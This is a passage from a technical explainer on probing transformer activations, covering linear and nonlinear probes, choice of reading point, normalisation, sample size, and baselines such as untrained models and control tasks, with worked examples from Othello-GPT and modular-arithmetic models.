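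The network gives its answer at the third position, where r_pre is the same for every input, so all information about the two numbers has to arrive through attention. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn studied r_mid at this position with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. The two classes were already clearly separated on a plot of the first two directions. The boundary between them had a corner, because an input belonged to class 1, roughly, if it passed a threshold on each of two directions. This rule, applied to r_mid, gave the same answer as the full network for 97.4% of the inputs. After the MLP, a single straight boundary was enough to separate the classes.

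They fitted the rule to the same inputs they tested it on. This matters little because the rule has only a handful of adjustable numbers for 12,769 inputs, though it would be a problem for a large probe. The network evidently relies on the two directions, since its accuracy fell only from 98.6% to 97.1% when they replaced the other 126 directions of r_mid with values from other inputs.

That the classes are already apart at r_mid might suggest that attention does the difficult part. To see how much it does, they fixed every attention weight at its average over all inputs. With fixed weights, r_mid is just a sum:

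```
r_mid = constant + (vector for the first number) + (vector for the second number)
```

This simplified network still agreed with the original on 92.9% of inputs. Attention therefore does little more than fetch two stored vectors and add them. The separation between classes comes mostly from the vectors the network learned for each number. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn concluded that the network had largely memorised which pairs belong to which class, and argued that nobody could feasibly recover the original labelling rule from it.

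### The stream and the output of one layer

A probe on the residual stream measures what is available at that point, whichever layer put it there, while a probe on one layer's output measures only what that layer added. In the two-bit example, attention supplies the missing bit, but its output is only a, which is useless on its own for predicting the XOR. The MLP output is only c. When c is 1 the XOR is 0, but when c is 0 the XOR is 1 in two cases out of three, so no probe on c can be right more than 75% of the time. The XOR becomes a linear function of the stream only when the stream contains c as well as a and b.

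Probing a layer's output can also overstate the layer's contribution. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) trains probes on the difference between the stream after a layer and the stream before it, to isolate what that layer wrote. Subtraction removes the old vector, but the layer computed its update from that vector and may have copied part of it. If a head repeats the current token, a probe on its output will identify the token perfectly, but so would a probe on the stream before the head. To show that a layer wrote a quantity, one needs to use the same kind of probe on the stream before and after the layer and compare the results.

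Lepori and colleagues probed both the residual stream and the separate layer outputs in their arithmetic models and found very similar results. The attention layer's results had to match because they read at a position whose token never changes. At that position, r_mid is the attention output plus a constant, which a linear probe can absorb. The two reading points would not be interchangeable at a position where the token varies.

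Linear probes can combine the two readings. The stream is a sum of everything the layers have added to it, so a linear probe's prediction from the stream is also a sum, with one term for each layer. In the two-bit example, the prediction a + b − 2c consists of b from the token itself, a from attention and −2c from the MLP. A researcher can therefore fit one probe to the stream and then calculate how much each layer, or each attention head, contributed to the prediction.

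### Single attention heads

Nanda and colleagues (2023) used this property to find out how Othello-GPT learns which squares are empty. To see which heads were responsible for the rise from 76.8% to 98.9% across the first attention layer, they took 4,569 partial games that included the move A4 and made a second set with a different move in place of A4. They then compared how far each first-layer head's output pointed in the probe's direction for "A4 is empty" in the two sets.

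The result depended on who had played A4, because two of the heads attend only to moves by the player whose turn it is, and three others attend only to the opponent's moves. The layer as a whole tracks empty squares almost perfectly, since its heads together cover both players' moves. But a probe on just one of these heads would miss the discs that the other player had placed, which might lead someone to conclude that the model tracks empty squares badly.

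A high score on a single head can be just as misleading. In *Explaining the Explainer*, van Breda and Acar (2026) studied a transformer that reads data points and writes a formula that fits them. For operators such as sin and log, they searched for a circuit, a subset of heads and MLPs that is enough for the model to write that operator. In one version of the search, they replaced the activation of every component outside the circuit with its average. With only the 57 components of the sin circuit left running, sin was still among the model's three most likely symbols for every test formula. When they replaced the circuit's activations instead and left the rest running, sin was never among the top three.

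They then picked 10 components at random from each circuit and 10 from outside it, and trained probes on each one's output to predict whether the formula contains the operator. Half of the examples did, so guessing would give 50%. These are the average accuracies for circuits from that version of the search:

| Operator | Inside the circuit | Outside the circuit |
|---|---|---|
| log | 96% | 88% |
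| exp | 96% | 95% |
| sin | 94% | 93% |
| pow (powers) | 98% | 98% |
| tan | 92% | 94% |

The model could write sin without the components outside the circuit, but their outputs contained almost as much information about sin as the outputs of the components inside it. This is probably because every head reads from a stream that already contains the information and passes some of it into its output. Van Breda and Acar made 28 comparisons across all operators and search versions. Only two, both for log, were statistically significant at the 5% level, and one or two would be expected by chance.

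The paper describes the circuits as holding more "linearly decodable" information, but its probes have a hidden layer of 10 ReLU units, so their scores can't establish whether the information is linearly decodable. The probes also read an average over 50 internal positions. Averaging removes any information carried only by differences between positions, so a low score could result from the averaging even if the head's output contains the information.

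### Choosing a token position

The same probe target can be trivial at one position and informative at another. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Capability and Interpretability of Transformers on Multi-task Recurrence*, trained transformers on sequences in which a rule, such as addition, determines each number from the previous two, modulo 127. In one version, the rule can change at every step, and a tag before each number names the rule that produces it. In another, a single rule applies to the whole sequence and the model has to infer it.

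Suppose a probe is trained to predict which rule applies. At the position of a tag, a probe on r_pre in the first block will always be right, even in an untrained model, because the token itself is the answer. Without tags, identifying the rule takes at least three consecutive numbers, so a good score at any position means that attention has brought several numbers together. Untagged rules are also much harder to learn. The two-layer model of Chen and colleagues could learn a mixture of 10 tagged rules but only two untagged ones.

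When a task has several intermediate values, they may be easiest to read at different positions. The model that Darade and Thorat studied receives a number N, a base B and a digit position D, and must report the digit that multiplies B^D when N is written in base B. A linear probe predicted B^D best at the token for D, with an R² of 1.00 after the first block. It predicted the final answer best at the second output position, with an R² of 0.94 after the last of the ten blocks. Probing only one of these positions would have predicted either B^D or the answer poorly.

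They also read at the last digits of N and B as controls. In a prompt that gives N, then B, then D, attention cannot bring D to either position, because each position draws only on itself and earlier ones. A probe for B^D should therefore do badly there. If it does well, the target is probably predictable from N or B alone in that dataset.

When a researcher tries many positions and blocks, the highest score will be partly luck, especially if the test set is small. The researcher can keep this luck from inflating the reported score by choosing the best reading point on one part of the held-out data and reporting its score on another.

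### Normalisation

In most transformers, a layer does not read the raw residual stream. The models of Chen and colleagues normalise the vector before each attention or MLP layer, an arrangement known as pre-LayerNorm:

```
r_post = r_mid + MLP(LN(r_mid))
LN(r)  = gain · (r − mean of r) / (standard deviation of r) + bias
```

The mean and standard deviation are computed over the numbers within a single vector, and the model learns the gain and bias during training. r_post still depends only on r_mid at the same position, so the argument about information still holds. But the probe and the next layer may now receive different inputs. For example, a linear probe on the raw stream can easily tell (1, −1) from (3, −3). Dividing these vectors by their standard deviations, 1 and 3, turns both into (1, −1), so the next layer receives the same input.

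A probe on the raw stream can thus find a quantity that the next layer cannot read. Normalisation can also make a target easier for a linear probe to predict, because dividing by the length of the vectors removes variation in length that may be unrelated to the target. The normalised vector is the one to probe for finding out what the next layer has to work with. Splitting a linear probe's answer into contributions from each layer calls for the raw stream, because the normalised vector is no longer a simple sum of those contributions.

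Some studies also standardise the activations before fitting a probe, as *Stagewise and interpretable emergence of inside-outside computation in Transformer-based language models* (2026) does at every depth of its models. Standardising normally means subtracting each coordinate's mean over the whole dataset and dividing by its standard deviation. A linear probe could make this adjustment itself, because it is the same for every input, so standardising doesn't change the best possible linear score. It can change how easily the probe trains and how strongly a penalty on large weights affects it. Layer normalisation uses a different scale for each input, which no linear probe can imitate.

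### Why linear scores can fall with depth

Layers only add to the stream, so one might expect a quantity to stay decodable once it is there. It may not, because a layer can add something that cancels it. It can also become harder to decode without any loss of information. Suppose that in the two-bit example the MLP writes its result over a, and not into an unused part of the stream:

```
before the MLP:   (a, b)
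the MLP adds      ReLU(b) − 2 · ReLU(a + b − 1)   to the first number
after the MLP:    (a XOR b, b)
```

For the input (1, 1), for example, the MLP adds 1 − 2 = −1, and the first number goes from 1 to 0. Linear regression now predicts the XOR with an R² of 1, up from 0. Its R² for a has dropped from 1 to 0, because a is now the XOR of the two numbers in the stream. A probe with one hidden layer can still recover a every time.

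A linear probe's score can also fall when later layers write unrelated information along the directions the probe relies on. The probe then has to find a combination of directions in which these signals cancel, and with limited training data it may not find a good one.

Using a nonlinear probe as well as a linear one at both reading points helps to show whether a layer has removed or weakened information, or only changed its form. If the linear probe's score falls but the nonlinear probe's doesn't, the information is still there in another form. If both fall, the layer has probably removed the information from that position or made it too faint for either probe to find. In the model that computes a² − b², both probes did worse on a² after the MLP, which suggests that the MLP did more than change the form of a².

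For Othello-GPT, Nanda and colleagues trained linear probes to identify the discs that the latest move had flipped. They scored the probes by F1, which combines the share of flipped discs that a probe finds with the share of discs it labels as flipped that actually were. Over eight readings along the stream, F1 rose from 74.8 to 97.1 at the sixth, then fell to 96.3 at the last. They report only linear probes for this target, so the small drop could reflect either a loss of information or a change to a form that linear probes read less well.

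## Fitting linear and nonlinear probes and reading the gap between them

After choosing a target and a reading point, a researcher usually fits at least two probes there, one linear and one nonlinear. A gap between their scores can reveal how the model represents the target, but it can also come from how the researcher fitted the probes.

### Four kinds of probe

For numerical targets, the standard method is least squares. Let H be a table of activations with one row per example, and z the list of target values, with the mean subtracted from every column. The probe's weights are:

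```
w = (HᵀH + λI)⁻¹ Hᵀz
```

With λ = 0, these weights minimise the squared error on the training data. A positive λ penalises large weights, which makes the method ridge regression. Either way, the same data always give the same probe.

For labels, a softmax classifier has one weight vector per label:

```
p(c) = exp(w_c · h + b_c) / (sum over all labels k of exp(w_k · h + b_k))
```

The researcher adjusts the weights in small steps to minimise the cross-entropy, which is the average of −log p(correct label). For a linear classifier, every local minimum of this loss is a global minimum, so if the classifier does badly even on its training data, either the training stopped too soon or no linear classifier can fit that data well.

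The usual nonlinear probe has one hidden layer (biases left out here):

```
scores = W_1 · ReLU(W_2 · h)
```

*Emergent World Representations* used this form for Othello, and Lepori and colleagues used it with 256 hidden units for arithmetic. The probe's loss can have local minima, so the result depends on the starting weights and learning rate as well as the number of hidden units. It is worth training several probes before concluding that nonlinear probes fail.

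Kantamneni and colleagues (2024) devised the Taylor probe for quantities that a model might hold in an altered form. A transformer that has to multiply by w could store w² or log w in place of w itself. The Taylor probe looks for a polynomial of the quantity that is linear in the activations:

```
a_1·w + a_2·w² + ... + a_n·wⁿ  ≈  v · h
```

Canonical correlation analysis fits the coefficients a and the weights v together to maximize the correlation between the two sides.

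Suppose the activations contain w² and nothing else about w, and w is spread evenly between −0.75 and 0.75, the range in their experiment. Linear regression for w gets an R² of 0, because w and w² are uncorrelated over a symmetric range. A one-hidden-layer probe for w also gets 0, since w² doesn't reveal the sign of w. The Taylor probe with n = 2 sets a_1 to zero and gets a perfect correlation. It is a linear probe with an adjustable target, so it can succeed on a function of w that does not determine w.

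In a test on 25 transformers of different sizes that had to work out w from examples of x and wx, larger models mostly encoded w linearly, some models encoded it quadratically, and smaller ones often did not encode it at all. Powers of w above the square hardly improved the fit. An adjustable target makes chance correlations easier to find, so the target's coefficients a and the probe's weights v should both be fitted on the training data, and the probe should be scored on held-out data.

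### Sample size, penalties and splits

A probe with too few training examples will find patterns in noise. If the target has nothing to do with the activations, least squares with d inputs and n examples still reaches an average R² of d/(n − 1) on its training data. On new data, it does worse than a probe that always predicts the mean. These are the expected values for vectors of 128 normally distributed numbers:

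| Training examples | R² on the training data | R² on new data |
|---|---|---|
| 257 | 0.50 | −1.02 |
| 1,281 | 0.10 | −0.11 |
| 12,801 | 0.01 | −0.01 |

The number of examples should be many times the width of the activations. For Othello-GPT's 512-dimensional residual stream, Nanda and colleagues (2023) had 3.5 million games, and their linear probes converged after about 100,000 training samples. Nonlinear probes have more weights to fit. With 128 inputs, 256 hidden units and 113 labels, a probe like the one Lepori and colleagues used has about 62,000 weights, but 60% of the possible number pairs gives only about 7,700 training examples. Such a probe can memorise its training labels without learning anything that carries over to new pairs.

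A penalty on large weights reduces overfitting, but it can hide information that the model stores faintly. Suppose one coordinate of the activations equals s times the target, without any noise, and the target has a variance of 1. With 1,000 examples and λ = 10, ridge regression on that coordinate gives:

```
R² = 1 − (λ / (1000·s² + λ))²

s = 1       R² = 1.00
s = 0.1     R² = 0.75
s = 0.01    R² = 0.02
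```

The coordinate determines the target exactly in all three cases. Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation before fitting removes the difference, but it also magnifies coordinates that contain only noise. To choose λ, a researcher can compare several values on a validation set separate from both the training and final test data.

The researcher should calculate the means and standard deviations for standardization from the training data alone, then apply them to the test data. In cross-validation, where each part (or fold) of the data serves once as the test set, this means recalculating them for every fold. With thousands of examples, including the test data would barely change a mean. Including it is a more serious mistake in steps that use the target, such as keeping only the coordinates that correlate best with it, because chance correlations in the test data then affect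 which inputs the probe receives.

The choice of token positions affects the scaling too. Nanda found in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* (2023) that residual vectors at the first move are about 20 times as long as those at other moves. If one position in 59 has 20 times the spread of the rest, the overall standard deviation is about 2.8 times that of the other 58, and dividing by it would shrink the vectors at those 58 positions. He trained his probes without the first and last five moves, which also made the task somewhat easier.

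Testing a probe on a random split of the examples may not show whether the activations contain the quantity it predicts. For example, 7 and 106 have the same square modulo 113. If a probe is trained to predict a² modulo 113 on a random split of the input pairs, both numbers occur in the training data, so the probe can learn the right label for each even if the activations contain only a. If the researcher keeps 106 out of the training data but leaves 7 in, a probe that reads the square should still label 106 correctly, but there is no reason to expect this of a probe that reads a. A failure on this test is less informative than a success, because the probe might have relied on a even though the activations also contain a².

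Circuit probing uses a similar idea in its scoring. It compares each output with one stored example per label, so a method that identifies only individual numbers gets about 50% on squares. Lepori and colleagues found that, in the model trained on (a² + b) mod 113, circuit probing scored 54.9% on b², which the task doesn't need, while linear and nonlinear probes both scored 100%.

For a target such as a + b, the test set should contain pairs that don't appear in the training data, though each number does. When the inputs are sequences, all activations from one sequence should go in the same set. *Emergent World Representations* split individual activations at random, so the training and test sets could contain positions one move apart in the same game. Nanda and colleagues tested on 1,000 separate games, but the first positions still overlap because Othello has only four possible opening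 moves.

### What each combination of results leaves open

With a linear and a nonlinear probe at the same reading point, there are four possible combinations:

| Linear probe | Nonlinear probe | Explanations that remain |
|---|---|---|
| succeeds | succeeds | The model holds the quantity in linear form, or holds something else from which it follows, such as a copy of the input |
| fails | succeeds | The model encodes the quantity nonlinearly, or it holds simpler quantities linearly and the probe combines them |
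| succeeds | fails | The researcher fitted the nonlinear probe badly |
| fails | fails | The quantity is absent, too faint, or in a form that neither probe could learn from the data |

A nonlinear probe with enough ReLU hidden units can compute any function a linear probe can, because ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) = x. If it scores clearly lower than the linear probe, the cause must be too few hidden units, overfitting or poor training, so the gap is not evidence about the model.

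Even when both probes fail to decode a quantity, the activations may still contain information about it. In the model that computes a² − b², both kinds of probe decoded a² and −b² perfectly after attention, yet the nonlinear probe scored only 1% on a + b. The two squares narrow a and b to two candidates each, so their sum has at most four possible values. An ideal probe could therefore have recovered the squares and picked one of those values, scoring at least 25%. The trained probe probably fell short because modular addition is hard to learn from a few thousand examples.

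When only the nonlinear probe succeeds, we cannot tell from the score alone whether the model or the probe did the last step of the computation. Othello-GPT is the best-known example.

### Black and white in Othello-GPT

In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), linear probes that classified each board square as black, white or empty never had an error below 20%, compared with 1.7% for nonlinear probes. On an untrained copy of the model, nonlinear probes did only 1 to 2.5 percentage points better than linear ones, so their low error on the trained model depended on something it had learned. The paper concluded that if the model represented the board, it did not do so in a simple linear form.

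According to Nanda, Chris Olah, another interpretability researcher, predicted that the probe was doing computation on top of a linear representation, while Martin Wattenberg, one of the paper's authors, thought the representation was truly nonlinear.

Nanda found the answer while looking at single neurons. One neuron in layer 5 responded on odd moves when D1 was white and E2 was black, and on even moves when the colours were reversed. Black plays the odd moves, so in both cases D1 held a disc of the opponent and E2 a disc of the player to move. Storing the board relative to the player to move is natural because the same rules for legal moves then apply to both players.

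Absolute colour is the XOR of relative colour and whose turn it is, and a linear probe cannot compute an XOR. The direction that means "black" when black is to move means "white" one move later, so a linear probe trained on all moves has to average two opposite directions. To test this explanation, Nanda trained one linear probe on odd moves and another on even moves. With the turn fixed, each was nearly perfect. Their directions were almost exact negatives of each other, and each probe worked on the other player's moves once he swapped its black and white labels, though less well at the corners.

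The explanation also accounts for the linear probe's score. About 53% of the squares in the original data were empty, so a probe that always recognised empty squares and guessed the colour of each disc at random would be right 0.53 + 0.47/2 = 76.5% of the time. Nanda and colleagues report about 75% for linear probes on colour, against 98.7% for nonlinear ones at their best reading point. With the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty", the linear probe scored 99.6%.

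Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, trained their own eight-layer model and compared the two sets of labels after every block. The table adds the nonlinear accuracies from *Emergent World Representations*, which belong to a different training run of the same architecture:

| After block | Linear, black/white/empty | Nonlinear, black/white/empty | Linear, mine/yours/empty |
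|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.7% | 88.7% | 90.8% |
| 2 | 75.8% | 92.5% | 94.8% |
| 3 | 75.7% | 95.2% | 97.1% |
| 4 | 75.7% | 96.6% | 98.3% |
| 5 | 75.6% | 97.6% | 99.1% |
| 6 | 75.4% | 98.2% | 99.5% |
| 7 | 74.9% | 98.3% | 99.5% |
| 8 | 74.9% | 95.4% | 99.5% |

The similar table that Nanda and colleagues published lists 90.9% for mine, yours and empty at the start of the residual stream. That figure almost certainly belongs to the reading after the first block, where Hazineh and colleagues found 90.8%. The vector at the start of the stream contains only the latest move and its position, and the nonlinear colour probe in the same column scores 63.4%.

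### Later work on Othello-GPT

Hazineh and colleagues also trained smaller models, including one with a single layer and a single attention head that still chose a legal move about 95% of the time. Linear probes that classified squares as mine, yours or empty did about as well after the first layer of a one-layer model as after the first layer of an eight-layer one. One attention layer can separate the player's own moves from the opponent's and so identify who placed each disc, which presumably accounts for much of the probes' accuracy. The remaining errors would then come mostly from discs that have changed colour since they were placed. Interventions on the one-layer models suggested that they did not use the board they represented.

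In 2025 two groups re-examined the finding with methods other than standard probes. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* objects that trained probes can pick up spurious correlations and do not show how a model arranges information as a whole. It instead compares models by fitting a linear map from the final-layer activations of one to those of another, and reports very similar features across seven model families. This method needs no board labels, but it gives less specific evidence about the board, since two models that predict nearly the same legal moves could have matching final layers for that reason alone.

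Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, fitted decision trees to predict each neuron's activation from the board in relative colours, the latest move and the discs it flipped. Each prediction required at most four yes-or-no questions. For 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5, the trees reached an R² above 0.7. Trees that used linear probe readings instead of the true board did about as well. This supports the relative labels more directly than another probe score would, because the neurons are part of the model's computation. A tree that used black and white would need an extra question about whose turn it is.

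### A quantity that the task does not need

In Othello-GPT, the nonlinear probe's success led researchers to a real representation, though its form differed from what they had assumed. In one of the arithmetic models of Lepori and colleagues (2023), only the nonlinear probe could decode a quantity that the model did not need.

The model receives a token for task 1 or task 2, three numbers a, b and c, and a final separator, where it gives its answer. The answer depends only on a mod 29 and b mod 31 in task 1, and only on a mod 29 and c mod 23 in task 2.

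At the separator position after the attention layer, linear probes, nonlinear probes and circuit probing all decoded the two remainders that the current task needs. Only nonlinear probes also reliably decoded the remainder irrelevant to that task. Lepori and colleagues take this as support for earlier doubts about whether expressive probes reflect what a network does.

A plausible explanation is that attention always brings in some trace of all three numbers, and the task token only changes how strongly or in what form. The nonlinear probe could then compute a remainder from a trace that a linear probe can't use. The activations can contain information about c even when it is irrelevant to task 1, so finding it there doesn't show that the model computes the remainder of c while solving that task.

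A linear probe would not have prevented every mistake of this kind. In the model trained on (a² + b) mod 113, linear probes decoded both a² and the irrelevant b² almost from the start of training, long before the model could answer new questions correctly. The probes needed only a copy of the input number to decode either square. The circuit probing score for a², by contrast, rose gradually.

### Arguments for and against simple probes

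The main argument for linear probes is that they look for information in a form the next layer can use directly. That layer starts by multiplying the residual stream (usually after normalisation) by a matrix, so it can extract a linearly encoded quantity in one step, as the probe does. A nonlinear probe can do further computation. Nanda gives the extreme case of a "probe" that is itself a powerful model, which could extract the list of moves from Othello-GPT's activations and work out the board from scratch. Even a perfect score from such a probe would show only that the activations contain the moves.

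One reply is that the model's own layers are nonlinear too. An MLP consists of a matrix, a ReLU and another matrix, the same structure as a one-hidden-layer probe. In the arithmetic models of Lepori and colleagues, the MLP has 512 neurons, twice the probe's number of hidden units. The next MLP could therefore in principle compute whatever such a probe can compute from r_mid. But the probe's success doesn't show that the MLP does so, because the researcher trained only the probe for that target.

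Some encodings are nonlinear, as in the models of Kantamneni and colleagues that store w². When the researchers changed the activations to represent w = 0.5, the outputs reflected both 0.5 and −0.5, as one would expect if the model had stored only the square. A researcher who tried only a linear probe for w would have concluded that these models contained no information about w.

However, a nonlinear encoding of one quantity is often a linear encoding of another. In these models, a linear probe succeeds with w² as its target, and in Othello-GPT it succeeds with relative colour. When there is a gap between the probes, it is therefore useful to look for a simple target that closes it. If a linear probe for the new target does as well as the nonlinear probe did, the researcher has learned what the nonlinear probe was adding. The new target needs testing on fresh data, because a researcher who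 tries enough targets will find one that fits by luck.

The best probe also depends on the question. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, combines ridge regression, MLPs and boosted decision trees to measure how much of the available information about a target a model has kept. A more powerful probe is better for that purpose, but it can be misleading about which steps the model has already carried out.

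### Checking whether the probe does the arithmetic

Operands are the inputs of a calculation, such as the two numbers in a sum. A probe that computes the answer itself from the operands should succeed wherever they are decodable. If the operands are decodable at two reading points but the probe succeeds only at the later one, the layers in between must have contributed to its success.

Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, used this check on Gemma 2 2B, a pretrained language model with 26 layers and about two billion parameters. Nobody has listed all of its candidate algorithms. Each question was to add two three-digit numbers with a sum below 1,000. At the equals sign, the probes had to predict the first digit of the correct sum, even when the model went on to answer wrongly. The 800 questions were balanced between right and wrong answers,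 with 70% used for training and 30% for testing.

They compared four probes: a linear regression onto the digit, a softmax classifier, an MLP with 512 hidden units, and a circular probe:

```
θ = atan2(w_1 · h, w_2 · h)
digit = 10 · θ / 2π
```

The circular probe projects the activations onto a plane and converts the angle into a digit. In the last few layers it did about as well as the softmax classifier and the MLP, and all three exceeded 90% accuracy. The regression did poorly in every layer. Sun and colleagues call the regression their linear probe, but a softmax classifier is linear too. The result therefore shows that an integer was the wrong form for the target, as it is for numbers represented on a circle in modular addition. It doesn't show that a nonlinear probe is necessary.

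Their result left open whether the model represented the correct sum or the probes were adding the two numbers themselves. Sun and colleagues therefore trained MLP probes to read the operands at layer 5:

| Digit | First number | Second number |
|---|---|---|
| Hundreds | 95.0% | 98.3% |
| Tens | 88.3% | 99.6% |
| Ones | 95.0% | 100% |

If the errors were independent, all six digits would be right for about 78% of the questions. A probe that could read the digits and add them would do at least that well on the sum, and probably better, because a mistake in the ones digit rarely changes the hundreds digit of the sum. The probes for the sum reached high accuracy only in much deeper layers, so they were not computing the sum from the digits.

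The probe could still make a smaller contribution. An MLP with one hidden layer may need that layer just to decode the digits, leaving no layer to add them. Later layers of the model could put the digits into a form that is easier to add, without adding them. Sun and colleagues take an intermediate view, that the probes refine partial and noisy information about the result.

A linear probe can do more of the computation itself for ordinary addition than for modular addition. If the activations encoded the sizes of both numbers linearly, the probe's weights could add them, and thresholds would give the first digit. The regression failed, which suggests that the sizes were not encoded this way. But it was trained on only 560 questions, with 2,304-dimensional vectors, so it might have missed a linear encoding.

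In toy tasks, the check can also show that the probe is doing the arithmetic. In the two-bit example, both bits are available at r_mid, and a probe with one hidden layer finds their XOR there before the model has computed it. For a disc's colour in Othello-GPT, the operands are relative colour and whose turn it is, and the turn follows from the position in the sequence except when a player has to pass. If the nonlinear probe combines the two, its accuracy should track the linear probe's accuracy for relative colour. It is 1 to 2.5 points lower after each of the first seven blocks and 4 points lower after the last. This fits Nanda's guess that the nonlinear probe had learned to compute the XOR itself.

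## Setting baselines for a probe score

A linear probe with 100% accuracy may have found a result the model calculated, or it may have looked up the right value for each input token. Lookup is often possible because activations usually keep some trace of the tokens. The accuracy a probe can gain from lookup depends on the width of the activation vectors and the number of different tokens.

### What a single token gives away

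In the modular-arithmetic models, each of the 113 numbers has its own vector of length 128, its embedding. Call these vectors e_0 to e_112, and suppose that a linear probe has to reproduce some table of values f(0), ..., f(112). Its weights w must satisfy one equation for each number:

```
w · e_a = f(a)     for a = 0, 1, ..., 112
```

These are 113 equations in 128 unknowns. If the embeddings are linearly independent (none is a weighted sum of the others), a solution exists for every table f. 113 random vectors of length 128 are linearly independent with probability 1, so the condition already holds before training.

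Three tokens in three dimensions are enough to see it:

```
e_0 = (1, 0, 1)     f(0) =  5
e_1 = (0, 1, 1)     f(1) = −2
e_2 = (1, 1, 0)     f(2) =  7

w = (7, 0, −2)
```

Any other three values would have worked too, with different weights. In the same way, a probe that reads the embedding of a can perfectly predict either a² mod 113 or 113 random numbers, one for each value of a. To predict labels, the researcher needs one set of weights per label, with f equal to 1 for the numbers that have the label and 0 for the rest. The correct label then always gets the highest score.

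Training can leave a linear probe unable to fit arbitrary values. The modular-addition model of Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) represents numbers mainly by sines and cosines at a few frequencies. If the embeddings contained only the sine and cosine at five frequencies, they would lie in ten dimensions, and a linear regression could fit few of the possible ways to assign a value to each of the 113 numbers.

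Testing the probe on new pairs of numbers doesn't expose the lookup, because each number in them also occurs in the training data.

Holding out whole token values is a stricter test. Suppose we leave the number 106 out of training. Because the embeddings are independent, for any value we choose, some w fits the other 112 numbers and predicts that value for 106. With random embeddings, the probe's prediction for 106 would therefore be a guess. The probe can do better than guessing on held-out numbers only if numbers with related targets have related embeddings.

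Even then, the layers may not have computed anything, because training also shapes the embeddings. If the embeddings reflect the size of each number, a probe for "greater than 56" will work on numbers it was not trained on, even before the first attention layer runs. The researcher can check for this by running the same test on the embeddings.

Holding out values doesn't work when the target is the number itself, because every label has to remain in the training data. It works well for squares, because 7 and 106 share a label, as do the numbers in 55 other pairs, so the researcher can hold out one number from each pair. But this leaves only 56 test numbers, even if thousands of input pairs contain them. An accuracy of 50% on 56 independent cases has a standard error of nearly 7 percentage points.

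### After attention adds two tokens

At the position where an arithmetic model gives its answer, the vector contains contributions from both numbers. If the attention weights are the same for every input, it is a sum:

```
r_mid = constant + u_a + v_b
```

Here u_a is what attention brings from the first number and v_b is what it brings from the second. If attention treats the two positions alike, u and v are the same function, and the inputs (7, 20) and (20, 7) produce the same vector, so no probe can recover which number came first. The best possible accuracy on b² is then about 51%, with 50% from guessing between the two numbers and the rest from pairs whose squares are equal.

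If attention treats the positions differently, a linear regression for a function of b alone has to match the table for b and also ignore a:

```
w · (v_b − v_0) = f(b) − f(0)     for b = 1, ..., 112
w · (u_a − u_0) = 0               for a = 1, ..., 112
```

There are now 224 equations but still only 128 unknowns, so most tables have no exact solution. When the vectors u_a and v_b point in random directions and have similar lengths, the best regression for an arbitrary table reaches an R² of about 128/224 = 0.57.

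Predicting a label is easier, because the correct label only has to score higher than the others. b² mod 113 takes 57 values, which are the labels. Suppose we fit one regression for each label, with a target of 1 when b² has that label and 0 otherwise. On the same random vectors, the correct label scores higher than a given wrong one by 0.57 on average, with a standard deviation of roughly 0.09. A linear classifier can therefore read b² almost perfectly from a sum of two random vectors, even though a regression on an arbitrary table explains little more than half of the variance.

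Only functions of a single number are available in this way. The sum a + b modulo 113 depends on both numbers, and a linear classifier given separate copies of a and b cannot get it right for every pair.

### The a² + b model during training

Data from Lepori and colleagues fit this account. They trained a one-layer transformer on a third of the possible inputs for (a² + b) mod 113. It memorised the training pairs early. Its accuracy on new pairs rose slowly for 10,000 epochs, then quickly, and was nearly perfect by epoch 17,500. This delayed generalisation is called grokking.

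At checkpoints throughout training, they probed the residual stream after the attention layer for a², which the task requires, and for b², which it doesn't:

| Method | a² (needed) | b² (not needed) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | perfect from very early in training | 100% in the final model, steady throughout |
| Nonlinear probe | perfect from very early in training | 100% in the final model, steady throughout |
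| Circuit probing | rises gradually, above 90% before epoch 10,000 | 54.9% in the final model, steady throughout |

The linear and nonlinear scores are what one would expect from a vector that contains recognisable traces of the two numbers.

In circuit probing, a layer that only recognises individual numbers would score about 50% on squares. The score for b² stayed near that baseline, but the score for a² rose well above it, so the layer must have learned to treat the two numbers with the same square alike.

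That rise began long before the model generalised. Nanda, Chan and colleagues similarly found that the general algorithm forms gradually, even though test accuracy improves suddenly. An ordinary probe could show something similar if the researcher held out one number from each pair with the same square.

### Five controls

The untrained baseline is the score of the same kind of probe on a copy of the model with its initial random weights. It measures what the architecture provides without any learning. This score can be high. In *Beliefs in feedback*, it was an R² of 0.83 on belief states. Because the initial weights are random, averaging over several untrained copies is better than relying on one.

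The baseline can also be too low. In an untrained transformer with small weights, attention is nearly even, so the vector at the answer position is close to the symmetric sum, from which no probe can distinguish a from b. A probe for b² would probably do much worse there than in the trained model. Training could produce this gap just by making the heads treat the two positions differently, but the gap could be mistaken for evidence that the model had learned to square b.

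One baseline is to shuffle the training labels among the examples and fit the probe again. If the probe still does well on its training data, it has enough weights to memorise noise. If the probe beats guessing on held-out data with correct labels, the code or the data split probably has a fault. Repeating the shuffle many times shows how high a score can get by luck, including by choosing the best of many layers. When several examples come from one game or sequence and share a label, the researcher should shuffle the labels between sequences and keep them together within each one, because shuffling them individually would hide any leak between positions of the same sequence.

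This control does not detect lookup. Random reordering breaks the link between tokens and labels, so a probe that relied on the identity of b fails on the reordered data, and its original 100% looks impressive by comparison.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, keep that link. In a control task, each word gets a random label, which it has everywhere it occurs, in the training and test data alike. Nothing about the word's meaning or grammar helps to predict this label, so a probe can succeed only by memorising words. They define selectivity as the difference between the two scores:

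```
selectivity = accuracy on the real target − accuracy on the control task
```

A large probe can memorise random labels for more words, which lowers its selectivity and is a reason to use small probes. But in modular arithmetic, even a linear probe can memorise a random label for every number, because there are fewer numbers than dimensions.

The control task for b² would give each value of b a random label, with the same label frequencies as the squares. If the vector contains recognisable copies of a and b, the probe predicts both b² and the random labels almost perfectly, so selectivity is close to zero. If a model had kept only the square of b, pairs such as 7 and 106 would produce the same vector but usually have different random labels. The probe could then predict the random label correctly for only about half of the numbers, and selectivity would be near 50 points.

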